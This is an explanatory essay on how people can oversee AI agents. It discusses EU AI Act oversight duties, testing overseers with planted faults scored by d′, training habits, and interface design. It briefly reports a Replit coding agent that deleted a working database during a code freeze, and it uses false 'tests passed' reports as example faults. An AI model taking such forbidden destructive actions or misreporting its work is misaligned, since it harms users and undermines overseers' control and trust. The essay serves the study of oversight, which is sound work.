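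Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that it is too early to dismiss oversight when few people have said clearly what it requires. Green's own article includes a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Many of the failures Green describes also seem to come from problems an organisation might be able to fix, such as poor information or conflicting instructions. However, listing the conditions for effective oversight doesn't show that real organisations can meet them.

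Gaube and colleagues concede that some oversight may be humanly impossible and that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. They propose treating human oversight as one safety measure among several and judging it by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe.

Green's evidence comes mostly from people who assess a single prediction, often one they can't yet check, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. Maya can rerun her simulation, compare two versions of a file or restore a backup. This gives her a better chance of catching her agent's mistakes, but it doesn't show that she will.

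Under Green's proposed remedy, a government agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. It would then have to show by experiment that people can oversee it, starting with lay people in a laboratory and moving on to the staff who would do the job. The public or its representatives would have to approve the agency's report before anyone used the system. A private company may not want a public vote on its file-sorting agent, but it could run the experiment.

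### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives separate duties to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them at work. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Sterz and colleagues quote its list of what an overseer must be able to do from the version the European Parliament approved in 2024. The list includes understanding the system's "relevant capacities and limitations", watching for automation bias, interpreting the output correctly, overriding it, and halting the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

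Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to ordinary systems too. The Digital Omnibus, an amending act in force since 27 July 2026, weakened it. According to the explanatory notes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old article obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, which was a burden, particularly for smaller firms. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

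The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, gives a 16-month delay for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and a 12-month delay for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The oversight duties will therefore apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for the products.

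The delay happened partly because the technical standards, which are supposed to turn the Act's general duties into practical instructions, were late. Sterz and colleagues point out that even with the standards in place, a court may still have to decide whether a particular arrangement is effective.

Article 26 requires overseers to be competent but doesn't define competence or specify how a deployer should test it. This generality is reasonable because overseeing a medical scanner takes different knowledge from overseeing a hiring tool. But a company could send its staff on a short course, file the certificates and never find out whether anyone can spot a failure.

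Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. That gap would affect Maya, because her agent pointed the simulation at a copy of blade.csv and the thrust figure was a correct result for the wrong file. But an agent that tidies engineering files would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it. Her employer would owe her only the support for AI literacy under Article 4.

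### A specification for one overseer

Suppose the company lets an agent reorganise the shared drive where Maya's team keeps its simulations. The agent can move, edit and delete files and run commands, and a cloud service copies every change to the whole team's computers. The company could list what Maya must be able to do, which is easier to test than a list of topics she should have studied.

| Maya must be able to | For example | What she needs to know about |
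| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict what an action will change | Say which simulations will break if the agent moves a folder | File paths, permissions, synchronisation |
| Recognise a wrong result | Notice that a new blade angle leaves the thrust unchanged | Turbines, and what each automatic check covers |
| Trace a failure to its cause | Find the command that redirected a script | Scripts, the harness's record, the agent's context |
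| Undo the damage | Stop the agent, withdraw its access and restore the right files | Backups, earlier versions, time limits on recovery |

Maya's predictions are most useful before she approves an action. If the agent asks to delete a folder of duplicates, she should know that the deletion will skip the Trash and spread to everyone else's computers, and that the supposed originals may be only placeholders.

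To recognise a wrong result, Maya sometimes needs information that isn't in the agent's record. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a made-up reference in a scientific paper, which can look exactly like a real one, so a checker has to search the literature. Similarly, the entry "400 files copied" looks the same whether the agent copied the current versions or last year's. Maya can tell which it copied if she has checksums from before the move, but asking a second AI to read the same record won't help.

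Some actions can't be undone, so the overseer has to check them beforehand. Li and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a working database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software. They also offer a way to calculate how many steps an agent should take between checks. If each step has a probability of at least *p* of being right, given that the earlier steps were right, then *L* steps in a row are all right with a probability of at least *p*ᴸ.

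With *p* at 95%, 13 steps have at least a 51% chance of all being right, and 14 steps fall just below half. A company that wanted a 90% chance could allow only two steps between checks, or ten if each step were 99% reliable. But few companies know *p* for their own tasks, and it may be much lower for an unusual request than for a routine one. A deletion still needs a check beforehand, however few steps the agent has taken.

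The specification extends well below the chat window, covering the harness, its commands, file paths and synchronisation. It excludes disk blocks and the inner workings of the language model. A layer belongs in it if a fault there could look like success from above and understanding the layer would change what Maya does. A failing disk can also damage a file unnoticed, but she would restore the backup and call the IT department whether or not she understood disk blocks. The starship panel experiments support this limit, since knowing the connections helped far more than knowing the theory.

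Maya doesn't have to do all of this alone. If the IT department restores backups, she needs to know whom to call and how long deleted data can be recovered, and the IT department needs to know that restoring them is its job. The specification is only a reasoned guess about what helps, so the company should change it if people who meet it catch no more failures than people who don't.

### Why asking people isn't enough

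The easiest test is to ask Maya how well she understands the agent, but she might overestimate her understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices worked and rate themselves again. People's ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

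The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures and stories. It was strongest for devices with visible working parts, perhaps because people mistake what they can see for what they know. An agent that shows a running list of its steps might create the same illusion. The practitioners who said they fully understood agents were also most confident about what they could see.

Self-ratings tended to match test results in two of the experiments on AI-written code, but a company can't infer from a tendency across a group whether Maya in particular would catch a bad deletion.

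The company could test her better by showing her a command and asking her to predict which files it will change, or which version of blade.csv the simulation will read afterwards. The best questions are ones that people with a common but mistaken mental model would answer incorrectly. A question about moving a file that no program uses is too easy, because someone who thinks of the drive as one big bucket would also get it right.

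Asking for an explanation shows whether a correct prediction came from understanding or luck. It can also show where the understanding stops, for instance if Maya can describe the command but not what the cloud service does next. But marking explanations takes time, and people can pass a quiz on a system without using what they learned, as happened with the starship panel. So the company also has to watch what Maya does when nobody has told her where the problem is.

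### Planting faults

Fault injection provides that test. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend tracking how many planted errors reviewers catch. They use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer exists but cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. Counting approvals won't reveal this, because if Maya approves almost everything, the agent may be very good or she may have stopped checking its work.

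The company could copy the shared drive and give Maya 200 of the agent's changes to review, ten of them with planted faults. For example, one script might read an outdated file, and one report might list tests as passed that never ran. She should have her usual tools and amount of time, and shouldn't know how many faults there are. Because she works on a copy, a missed fault does no damage.

The number of faults she catches isn't enough by itself, since she could catch all ten by flagging every change. The test also has to count false alarms. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, and psychologists who study such tasks use a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

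d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faults the person catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes they flag. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.28 for 10%.

The formula is based on the idea that every change looks suspicious to some degree, and faulty ones look more suspicious on average. The overseer flags anything above a certain level of suspicion. If the suspicion levels of sound and faulty changes each form a bell curve of the same width, d′ is the distance between the two peaks. An overseer who is only guessing scores 0.

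Suppose Maya catches eight of the ten faults and wrongly flags 19 of the 190 sound changes. Her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 10%, so her d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. Three colleagues take the same test.

| | Faults caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 190) | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maya | 8 | 19 | 2.1 |
| Jonas | 5 | 19 | 1.3 |
| Priya | 8 | 95 | 0.8 |
| Lena | 5 | 3 | 2.1 |

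Priya catches as many faults as Maya but also flags half the good changes, so her colleagues would soon stop listening to her. Jonas and Lena both miss half the faults, for different reasons. Lena distinguishes good changes from bad ones about as well as Maya but speaks up only when she is very sure, so the company could ask her to flag more of her doubts. Jonas flags as many good changes as Maya and still misses more faults, so he needs to get better at telling good changes from bad ones.

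An overseer with a good d′ can still raise too many false alarms for the job. In the test, eight of the 27 changes Maya flags are faulty. If only one change in a thousand were faulty in everyday work, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give her about 125 false alarms for every fault she caught. The company would then have to decide how much checking it is willing to do to catch each fault.

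### What ten faults can show

Ten faults are too few to say much about one person. If Maya catches eight, her true hit rate could plausibly be between about 44% and 97% (a 95% confidence interval). Even if her false-alarm rate were known exactly, her d′ could be between about 1.1 and 3.2. For Jonas, the range is about 0.4 to 2.2, which overlaps Maya's. Two equally good overseers, each with a true hit rate of 65%, would differ by three or more faults about one time in four, so the company shouldn't promote Maya over Jonas on this result.

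With 100 faults and the same hit rate, Maya's range would shrink to about 1.8 to 2.4. But if one change in 20 had a fault, she would have to review 2,000 changes. The company could plant more faults among fewer changes, although she might then start to expect them and look harder than she does at work. It could also spread the faults over several months, or combine the results of many overseers. The company would learn little about Maya from combined results, but it could learn whether its way of reviewing changes works at all.

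A perfect hit rate makes d′ infinite, because z(100%) is infinite. Testers often count a perfect score as half a fault missed, which gives a hit rate of 95% with ten faults. At Maya's false-alarm rate, d′ would then be about 2.9, but that figure depends more on the adjustment than on her performance.

An average can also hide a failure to catch the most serious fault. If one of the two faults Maya missed deleted a file's only copy, it could do more harm than the other nine combined. The company should report results for such faults separately and plant enough of them to estimate how often overseers catch them.

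The measure d′ covers only detection. The pilots in the simulator noticed almost every faulty instrument but often handled the aircraft badly afterwards, and an overseer could also notice a fault and respond badly. After Maya flags a change, the company should ask her to find the cause and repair the copy, and record whether she succeeds and how long she takes. For each fault she misses, the company should check whether the harness's record showed the command that did the damage. If it didn't, Maya may know everything in the specification and still have had no way to find the fault.

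## Which training and working habits keep understanding up?

If Maya misses a planted fault that the agent's record clearly showed, her company knows she needs help but not what kind. The company could make her explain the agent's code before she uses it, have her work without the agent now and then, or give her more planted faults for practice. Programmers have tried some of these measures, and pilots, doctors and airport screeners have used others for years.

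### Explaining code before using it

In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested compulsory explanations on 78 American novices. Most were students, and the rest had recently graduated from short programming courses. They knew basic JavaScript but had never worked professionally with React, a library for building web pages. They had up to 90 minutes to build a course enrolment page that warned students when two courses clashed.

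One group of 26 worked by hand with the official documentation. A second group of 26 used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a code editor and could insert its code with one click. A third group of 26 used the same assistant but had to get past an "Explanation Gate".

When someone in this group tried to insert code, a window blocked the change and prompted them to explain the code's causal logic and how it handled "state updates" (changes to information the page keeps, such as the list of chosen courses). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then graded the answer from 1 to 5. An answer that only described what the user would see got a 1. To get a 3, the person had to explain how the parts worked together and why. If the score was below 3, GPT-4o generated two or three guiding questions that didn't reveal the answer, and the person tried again. If they edited the file directly instead, the software undid the edit.

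The gate appeared about 6.6 times per person, and people needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass it. Most rejected answers just repeated the request or the names in the code.

Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and planted a fault in each participant's program. The program no longer waited for the server to confirm an enrolment, so a course could appear on the page and vanish when the user reloaded it. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the fault.

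| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average building time | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Automatic checks passed | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Failed the repair | 8 of 26 (30.8%) | 20 of 26 (76.9%) | 10 of 26 (38.5%) |

Users spent a median of 14.2 minutes on the gate and still finished well before the people working by hand. They also failed the repair only half as often as people with unrestricted AI. The groups were small, so the true gap in failure rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points, but even a 14-point gap would matter.

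The gap between the gate and working by hand is only two people, so it is very little evidence. The comparison is also unfair because the people working by hand had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out. They were therefore repairing less complete programs, which could have made the fault easier or harder to find.

A bigger problem is that the gate's questions repeatedly covered state updates, and the planted fault was in a state update. Of the gate users who repaired it, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. They may have understood their programs better, or the questions may simply have directed them to the relevant part. A second fault elsewhere, such as in the warning about clashing courses, would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

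Gate users also spent about 36 minutes writing, reading or explaining code, while people with unrestricted AI spent about 18. Sankaranarayanan concedes that the interruption itself may have helped, regardless of what people wrote in the window. A group that had to wait two minutes before inserting code would have been a useful comparison.

### The "epistemic debt" formula

Sankaranarayanan combines the results into a figure for "epistemic debt", an idea close to cognitive debt:

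epistemic debt = average share of checks passed − share of people who made the repair

This gives 92.4 − 23.1 = 69.3 points for unrestricted AI, 89.1 − 61.5 = 27.6 for the gate, and −4.0 for working by hand. The negative result supposedly shows that building something yourself more than cancels the debt.

Subtracting one number from the other makes little sense, because the first is an average score for programs and the second is the proportion of people who succeeded at one task. A harder repair would raise everyone's debt even if nobody understood any less. A group could also reduce its debt by building worse programs, and 3.3 of the 41.7 points by which the gate "reduced" debt come from its users' programs passing fewer checks. The repair rates alone are more informative than the debt figure.

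Participants also did the repair right after building. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, the gap between students with and without ChatGPT was about the same two days later, so the gate's benefit might last at least that long, but nobody has tested it over months. Nobody has tested this gate on experienced programmers either, who may already understand most of the code they insert and find the questions a nuisance. Even among the novices, 72% of gate users initially called it annoying or an obstacle.

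Some people do something similar voluntarily. Among those with unrestricted AI, the six who made the repair had asked for an average of 4.2 explanations each, while those who failed had asked for 0.4. This fits the patterns Shen and Tamkin found and has the same weakness, since people chose their own habits. One student in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) rewrote AI code until it made sense before using it. In *Prevent cognitive debt by manually retyping LLM-generated code*, Sethi (2026) describes having the assistant show its code in the chat and typing it in by hand. Sethi guesses that this makes the work twice as fast as it would be without AI, instead of ten times as fast.

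AI companies have also released learning modes for their assistants. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, nobody has evaluated whether two such modes from mid-2025 close the gap in understanding.

### Working without the automation

Aviation regulators have long asked airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand. In the United States, the FAA's notice *Manual Flight Operations* warned that errors in manual handling had increased and that constant use of the autopilot does not reinforce a pilot's skills. The later *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) asks airlines to encourage hand flying on normal flights when conditions permit, sometimes for the whole departure and arrival. The captain decides case by case, considering weather, traffic and fatigue. By then the FAA had also added manoeuvres to the training requirements, including flying by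 hand without a reliable airspeed reading, which Casner's pilots had handled badly.

The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It doesn't offer a quota itself, so airlines have to guess how much practice is enough.

European advice is more cautious. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which isn't mandatory, also says that pilots need practice, but it recommends carefully assessing when they should get it on commercial flights. Some European operators require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. EASA advises operators to check their flight data to see whether hand flying is making flights less precise. Maya's company has an easier choice, because she can practise moving files by hand on a copy of the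 shared drive without endangering anyone's work.

The best evidence for regular practice comes from *Flying the Needles*, in which Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance much better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. The researchers didn't assign pilots to routes, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a lack of practice is the most natural explanation. Haslbeck and Hörmann suggest extra training, or letting long-haul pilots fly some short routes.

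No one seems to have run a trial of AI-free practice among programmers. The website No AI Fridays urges software teams to switch off their AI assistants one day a week. It lists only one company, whose chief executive made the rule. The site cites studies of the harm AI can do but has no data on whether AI-free Fridays help.

Programming contests provide some indirect evidence. *When the Scaffold Stays On* followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI help, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick debugging retries. Users with stronger signs improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of elite contests. Perhaps the elite users kept practising while using AI to learn. But the site doesn't record who used AI, and someone who chose easier problems could also show these signs and improve slowly.

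Medicine doesn't seem to have such a trial either. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly tested clinicians' unaided performance after they had used AI, the Polish colonoscopy study. The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues removed the AI altogether after a period of use, so it can't show whether a regular day without AI would protect doctors who use it the rest of the week.

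In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues recommend monitoring doctors' detection rates before, during and after a hospital introduces AI. The recommendation rests on expert opinion, but monitoring would at least show a hospital whether its doctors were getting worse.

### How often do skills need refreshing?

Medical schools and hospitals use simulators to keep up skills that people rarely need. Researchers have found declines in skill after widely varying intervals. The first row below comes from *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, and the others from a review, *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*.

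| Skill | Decline after training |
| --- | --- |
| Resuscitating newborn babies | As early as 2 months |
| Managing emergency airways, using a defibrillator | 4 to 6 months |
| Keyhole surgery | 6 to 8 months |
| Inserting catheters for dialysis | Not until after a year |

Even similar studies differ on how long skills last. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* reports that some studies found a decline six months after simulator training, while others found that people had kept their skills for 14 months. A decline may also be partial. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, novices still had about 76% of their gain in speed after a year.

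Practical skill can also decline while knowledge improves. Between the first and second refresher courses in newborn resuscitation, the average practical score of people retrained after two months fell from 16.3 to 14.8 while their knowledge score rose from 16.6 to 17.6, so a written test would not have shown the decline.

Simulator practice can carry over to real work. *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 15 novices to train on a surgical simulator or receive no training. The trained group did better. Five months later, their simulator scores had slipped a little, but their operations on live pigs had not got worse.

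The company can't use these intervals to decide how often Maya should practise, because tracing a command depends on different skills from stitching a blood vessel. *Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation* (Sullivan, Elshenawy and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes initial, maintenance, booster and refresher training, partly by how competent the learner is when the training starts, and notes that there is little agreement on timing. The company could have her restore files from a practice copy after two months and again after six, then set the interval by how well she does. It would have to update the practice copy whenever the agent or the cloud service changed, or she would be rehearsing an outdated mental model.

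### Practising on planted faults

People, including radiologists and airport screeners, often miss things that rarely appear. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planting extra targets helps. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes. Only one screen in ten had a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 more screens with a T and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the original Ts and raised hardly any more false alarms.

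In a later experiment, 32 students searched for either a T or an O. They found 68.0% of the real targets without planted ones and 75.6% with them, so their misses fell by about a quarter. Eye tracking showed that they looked sooner at shapes resembling the target the researchers had planted most often, but didn't inspect more shapes.

In another experiment, however, students who saw planted examples of only one of the two targets got no better at finding the other. If Maya's company plants only false test reports, she may get better at spotting those and still miss a script that reads an outdated file. The company would need to vary the faults and add new kinds as the agent changes. Even then, the benefit might not carry over to her work, because finding a letter on a screen is much simpler than noticing that a thrust figure makes no sense.

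Many countries require airports to use a similar system, which projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had airport screeners rate a sample of these images, because some look unrealistic, and a screener who can tell which weapons are fake may learn little from them. The system tells screeners at once when they spot a planted weapon, and those whose monthly results fall too low must take more training. According to Becker and colleagues, airports have mainly used the system to train and monitor staff. The letter experiments can't settle whether it also helps screeners find real weapons.

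Software companies also run failure drills, in which staff deliberately switch off a server or cut a connection to see whether the system and the people on duty recover. The drills can expose a backup that doesn't work or an instruction that nobody can follow. But the case for using them as training rests mostly on custom. A team that restores the service in 20 minutes may have learned how from earlier drills, or may always have been able to.

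### Reviews that ask for reasons

A review can test understanding if the reviewer asks why the code works as well as whether it does. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines Google Summer of Code, a programme in which experienced volunteers mentor newcomers to open-source software. It draws on discussions from the mentors' mailing list and interviews with 15 mentors and organisers.

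Mentors used to judge newcomers by their work, but AI has made finished work weaker evidence of what they know. One mentor chose an applicant with a convincing proposal who turned out not to know Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Some organisations responded with rules about who or what had written the code, but mentors found it nearly impossible to prove that AI had written something.

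Rules about understanding are easier to check. One mentor asks newcomers why they did something a certain way and how they checked it, and notices if they can't answer. The newcomer may also learn from the conversation. But when another mentor asked for reasons in writing, the replies were AI-generated. Some organisations therefore ask applicants to share their screen and write code during an interview.

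This takes time. One mentor estimated that reviews took 20 to 30% longer when newcomers had disclosed using AI. Xing and colleagues didn't interview the newcomers or measure what they learned, so the study shows why mentors like asking for reasons but not how well it works.

An AI examiner could take over some of the questioning. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes one that talks to students about their own programs for 16 minutes. Its scores distinguished between students whom the course's tests could not tell apart. The scores were unrelated to the quality of the submitted code but correlated with students' performance across their degree. The examiner has yet to be compared with human examiners, and even a good exam may not teach students anything. But a company could use something similar to find out which parts of an agent's code nobody can explain.

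Adding a second reviewer is another option. *Vibe Coding* reports that Amazon required two-person review and formal approval for changes to about 335 critical systems for 90 days. Becker and colleagues report that visual search studies disagree on whether a second searcher reduces misses of rare targets. Two reviewers who only check that the tests pass will probably miss the same faults.

### Training newcomers when AI does the easy work

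Junior programmers used to learn on small scripts and minor repairs, which are now among the easiest jobs to give to AI. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil about how they decide when to use AI. Their main criterion was whether they could check the result. One said she used AI only for things she already knew how to do.

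That is a sensible rule, but she had to learn those things somehow. Employers increasingly want juniors who can judge AI's work, while shallow learning through AI makes that judgement harder to develop. Bastos and Ribeiro call this the "formative paradox". The interviewees came mostly from the researchers' own network and described their own habits, so the study can't show how much they had learned.

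People seem to develop this judgement partly by making mistakes. Five participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues said their own programming errors had taught them where to look for planted ones. A mentor in Google Summer of Code described hard debugging sessions that helped both mentor and newcomer grow. By contrast, one newcomer told a mentor to expect no more contributions until the newcomer's AI allowance renewed.

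A company can keep some easy jobs for juniors even if an agent would finish them sooner, and count the extra hours as training. It can also have a junior trace a planted fault while a senior colleague watches, or explain an agent's change before the colleague approves it. Some mentors want starter tasks that require knowledge of the particular project, so that newcomers can't paste them into a chatbot. These ideas are reasonable, but nobody has properly tested them. In medicine, Mori and colleagues found too little evidence even to say whether trainees should learn the basic skills before they start using AI.

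### Which measures survive a deadline?

| Measure | Best evidence | Main cost | Whom it helps most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory explanation | One experiment with novices, tested at once | About 14 minutes while building a small program | People who never learned |
| Regular work without AI | Comparisons of pilots, no trial with programmers | Slower work on those days | People whose skills are fading |
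| Simulator practice | Small medical studies with mixed results | Building the simulator and keeping it current | People whose skills are fading |
| Planted faults | Laboratory experiments on simple searches | Making varied faults and removing them safely | People who know what to look for but rarely see it |
| Reviews that ask for reasons | Mentors' accounts | Experienced colleagues' time | People who never learned |

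The explanation gate has the most direct evidence for programmers, although that evidence comes from one experiment. None of these measures is designed for people whose mental model is outdated. A planted fault or a reviewer's question can reveal the problem, but only if whoever prepares the fault or question knows what has changed.

A serious objection to all five is that organisations drop them when time is short. They take effort now, while the benefit may come months later or go unnoticed. In some teams, according to Bastos and Ribeiro, deadlines already assume that people use AI, so a junior who works by hand will look slow. One organisation left Google Summer of Code because it could not handle the extra work that AI created. Individuals take shortcuts too. One participant in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues described checking the generated code as "tests pass, zap, done."

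Rules can protect a measure from this pressure. Where the law requires airports to project images of weapons onto X-rays, they can't quietly stop, and the novices couldn't click past the explanation gate. But a manager can uninstall the gate, and a programmer in a hurry can ask a second chatbot to write the explanation.

A company could make the habit easier to keep by requiring explanations only for risky changes. In the experiment, the gate took roughly two minutes each time it appeared. At that rate, Maya would need about seven hours to explain all of an agent's 200 changes, but about 20 minutes to explain only the ten that delete files or redirect a script.

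## Can tools be designed to show what they hide?

Maya needs so much practice and checking partly because her tools show her so little. A tool that displayed the right information could save her some of that work. Control room designers faced this problem long before coding agents existed, because a power station operator can't see into the reactor and has to rely on dials and screens.

### One dial for every sensor

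Traditional control rooms have a separate dial for every sensor. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) imagine someone tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms and watching 15 dials, which give the position of the shoe, each arm and each lace in three dimensions. Even if every dial were accurate, the person would find it very hard to tell that a lace had snapped. Similarly, an agent's log may list every command correctly and still leave the overseer to work out what the commands do together.

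Vicente and Rasmussen call their alternative "ecological interface design", after ecological psychology, which studies how people and animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. The designer starts with the purpose of the process, such as supplying water at 40 °C, then works down through the physical laws it obeys, the flows of water and heat, and finally the valves, pumps and heaters. The display shows all these levels and the links between them, so an operator who sees that the water is too cold can follow the links down to the part responsible.

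### A leak and a blocked valve

Suppose 5 litres of cold water flow into a tank and 5 litres flow out every minute, while a heater keeps the tank at 40 °C. An ordinary display, like the one Vicente and Rasmussen use for comparison, shows the valve and heater settings, the water level and the temperature.

Then either something partly blocks the inlet valve, so that only 4 litres a minute get in, or the tank starts to leak a litre a minute. In both cases the level falls by a litre a minute while the valve settings look normal.

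The ecological display also shows the inflow as a bar at the top and the outflow as a bar at the bottom, with a line joining their ends. The line represents a physical law:

change in volume per minute = inflow − outflow

If the bars are equal, the line is vertical and the level should stay the same. If more water flows out than in, the line slants like the side of a funnel and the level should fall.

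| | Partly blocked valve | Leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valve settings (both displays) | Normal | Normal |
| Water level (both displays) | Falls | Falls |
| Temperature (both displays) | Slowly rises | Stays the same |
| Inflow bar (ecological display only) | Shrinks from 5 to 4 | Stays at 5 |
| Line between the bars (ecological display only) | Slants | Stays vertical |

With the blocked valve, the slanting line explains the falling level, and the short inflow bar next to an open valve shows where to look. With the leak, the level falls although the line indicates that it shouldn't, so water must be leaving by an unmetered route.

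A good operator could tell the two faults apart on the ordinary display. A partly blocked valve lets in less cold water, so the heater gradually warms the tank, whereas a leak doesn't change the temperature. The ecological display lets the operator see the difference, instead of having to think of it while the level is falling.

Vicente and Rasmussen argue that such a display should help even with faults its designer never imagined, because a faulty tank still obeys the laws of physics. They also admit a weakness, which they sum up as "You have to trust the designer". The dials for the shoe don't show how tight the laces are, because nobody expected a lace to break. Vicente and Rasmussen add that operators still need training, especially in handling faults.

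### Six months at the controls

Vicente and Rasmussen had not yet tested their display. Vicente later ran a six-month study with Klaus Christoffersen and Christopher Hunter. According to *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, participants controlled a simulated heating and water system, using either an ecological display or a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. They started the system up, adjusted it, shut it down, and dealt with both routine and unfamiliar faults.

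Overall, people with the ecological display noticed faults sooner, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them faster, so it helped with all three parts of an overseer's job. But performance also varied substantially from person to person, so a good display evidently doesn't make everyone an equally good operator.

Faster repairs could come from a better mental model or from a display that reduces how much people need to understand. *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* describes an experiment that came closer to testing understanding. Novices and experts in heat and fluid flow watched the simulated system, then had to diagnose what had happened and recall its state. The results favoured a display that included purposes and physical laws over one that showed only physical readings.

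A fault in a live simulation can also be harder for some people than for others, and someone who isn't using the broken part may never notice it. In *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*, Hajdukiewicz and Vicente therefore gave everyone the same disturbances. Sixteen engineering students, eight with each display, practised bringing two tanks to the right temperature and outflow and keeping them there for five minutes. After 60 trials, the researchers began changing how quickly the equipment responded, from ten times faster than normal to ten times slower.

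Students with the ecological display took 24% longer on these trials than on matching normal ones, while the other group took 43% longer. Both groups took nearly twice as long as before to reach their targets for the first time. The ecological display helped more after that, when students had to keep the tanks from drifting out of range again. The time this took rose by 58% with the ecological display and 112% without it.

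The ecological display contains more information than the ordinary one, so Hajdukiewicz and Vicente ran two experiments to test whether the extra numbers were enough on their own. People generally adapted less well when the display left out the information about flows and balances, or when it included this information without the graphics that combine it. A minority did well anyway by working out the relations themselves, as a good operator could with the leaking tank.

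### A map of the agent's program

A display can show how the parts of a program fit together, even though a coding agent's work follows no law as simple as the one for water in a tank. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that puts a diagram of the program next to the chat with the agent. Each box stands for something the program does, and arrows with labels such as "feeds into" connect the boxes. When the agent changes part of the program, the tool highlights the matching box.

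Sixteen developers used the same agent to add three features to a program that converts text into web pages. Eight had the diagram and eight had only the chat. They then answered questions about the program and could still look at the code and, if they had it, the diagram.

| | With the diagram | Chat only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median score on the features they had built (of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Group's points for how parts relate | 37 | 27 |
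| Group's points for exact places in the code | 7 | 17 |
| Median extra time on later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

The groups understood about the same amount overall, but different things. Knowing how parts relate is probably more useful to an overseer, since a search can find an exact place in the code. That kind of knowledge also helped people operate the starship panel. However, the developers with the diagram may have read some of the answers off it. The groups were also so small that the differences in both kinds of points could be due to chance.

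The difference in pace is clearer, because everyone in the chat-only group slowed down after the first task. But Chou and colleagues compared many measures and hadn't planned this comparison, so another experiment needs to confirm it. They also had an AI grade the answers, and no human checked the grades.

The experiment didn't test whether the diagram helps people find faults. All the developers' programs passed the provided tests and, unlike in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, nobody planted errors in them. A developer could know which parts of a program are connected and still miss a plus sign that should be a minus.

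People also have to look at the diagram. It updated 19 times to show which parts the agent had changed, but the developer looked into an affected part before making another request in only nine of these cases. All eight developers with the diagram admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. They may have seen little reason to check, because the tests were passing and the program wasn't theirs.

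Such a diagram might have helped Maya's team when the simulation kept reusing old results. Her colleague would have known to suspect the saved results after seeing a box called "Saved results" with an arrow to "Thrust". But Vibe-GUIDE's diagrams are meant to have no more than eight boxes, and a language model selects what goes in them. If the model left out the saved results, the diagram would still look complete, and the colleague would have no reason to suspect them. The line on the tank display comes from measured flows, but this diagram is an AI's interpretation of the code, so the overseer has to trust a language model as well as the designer.

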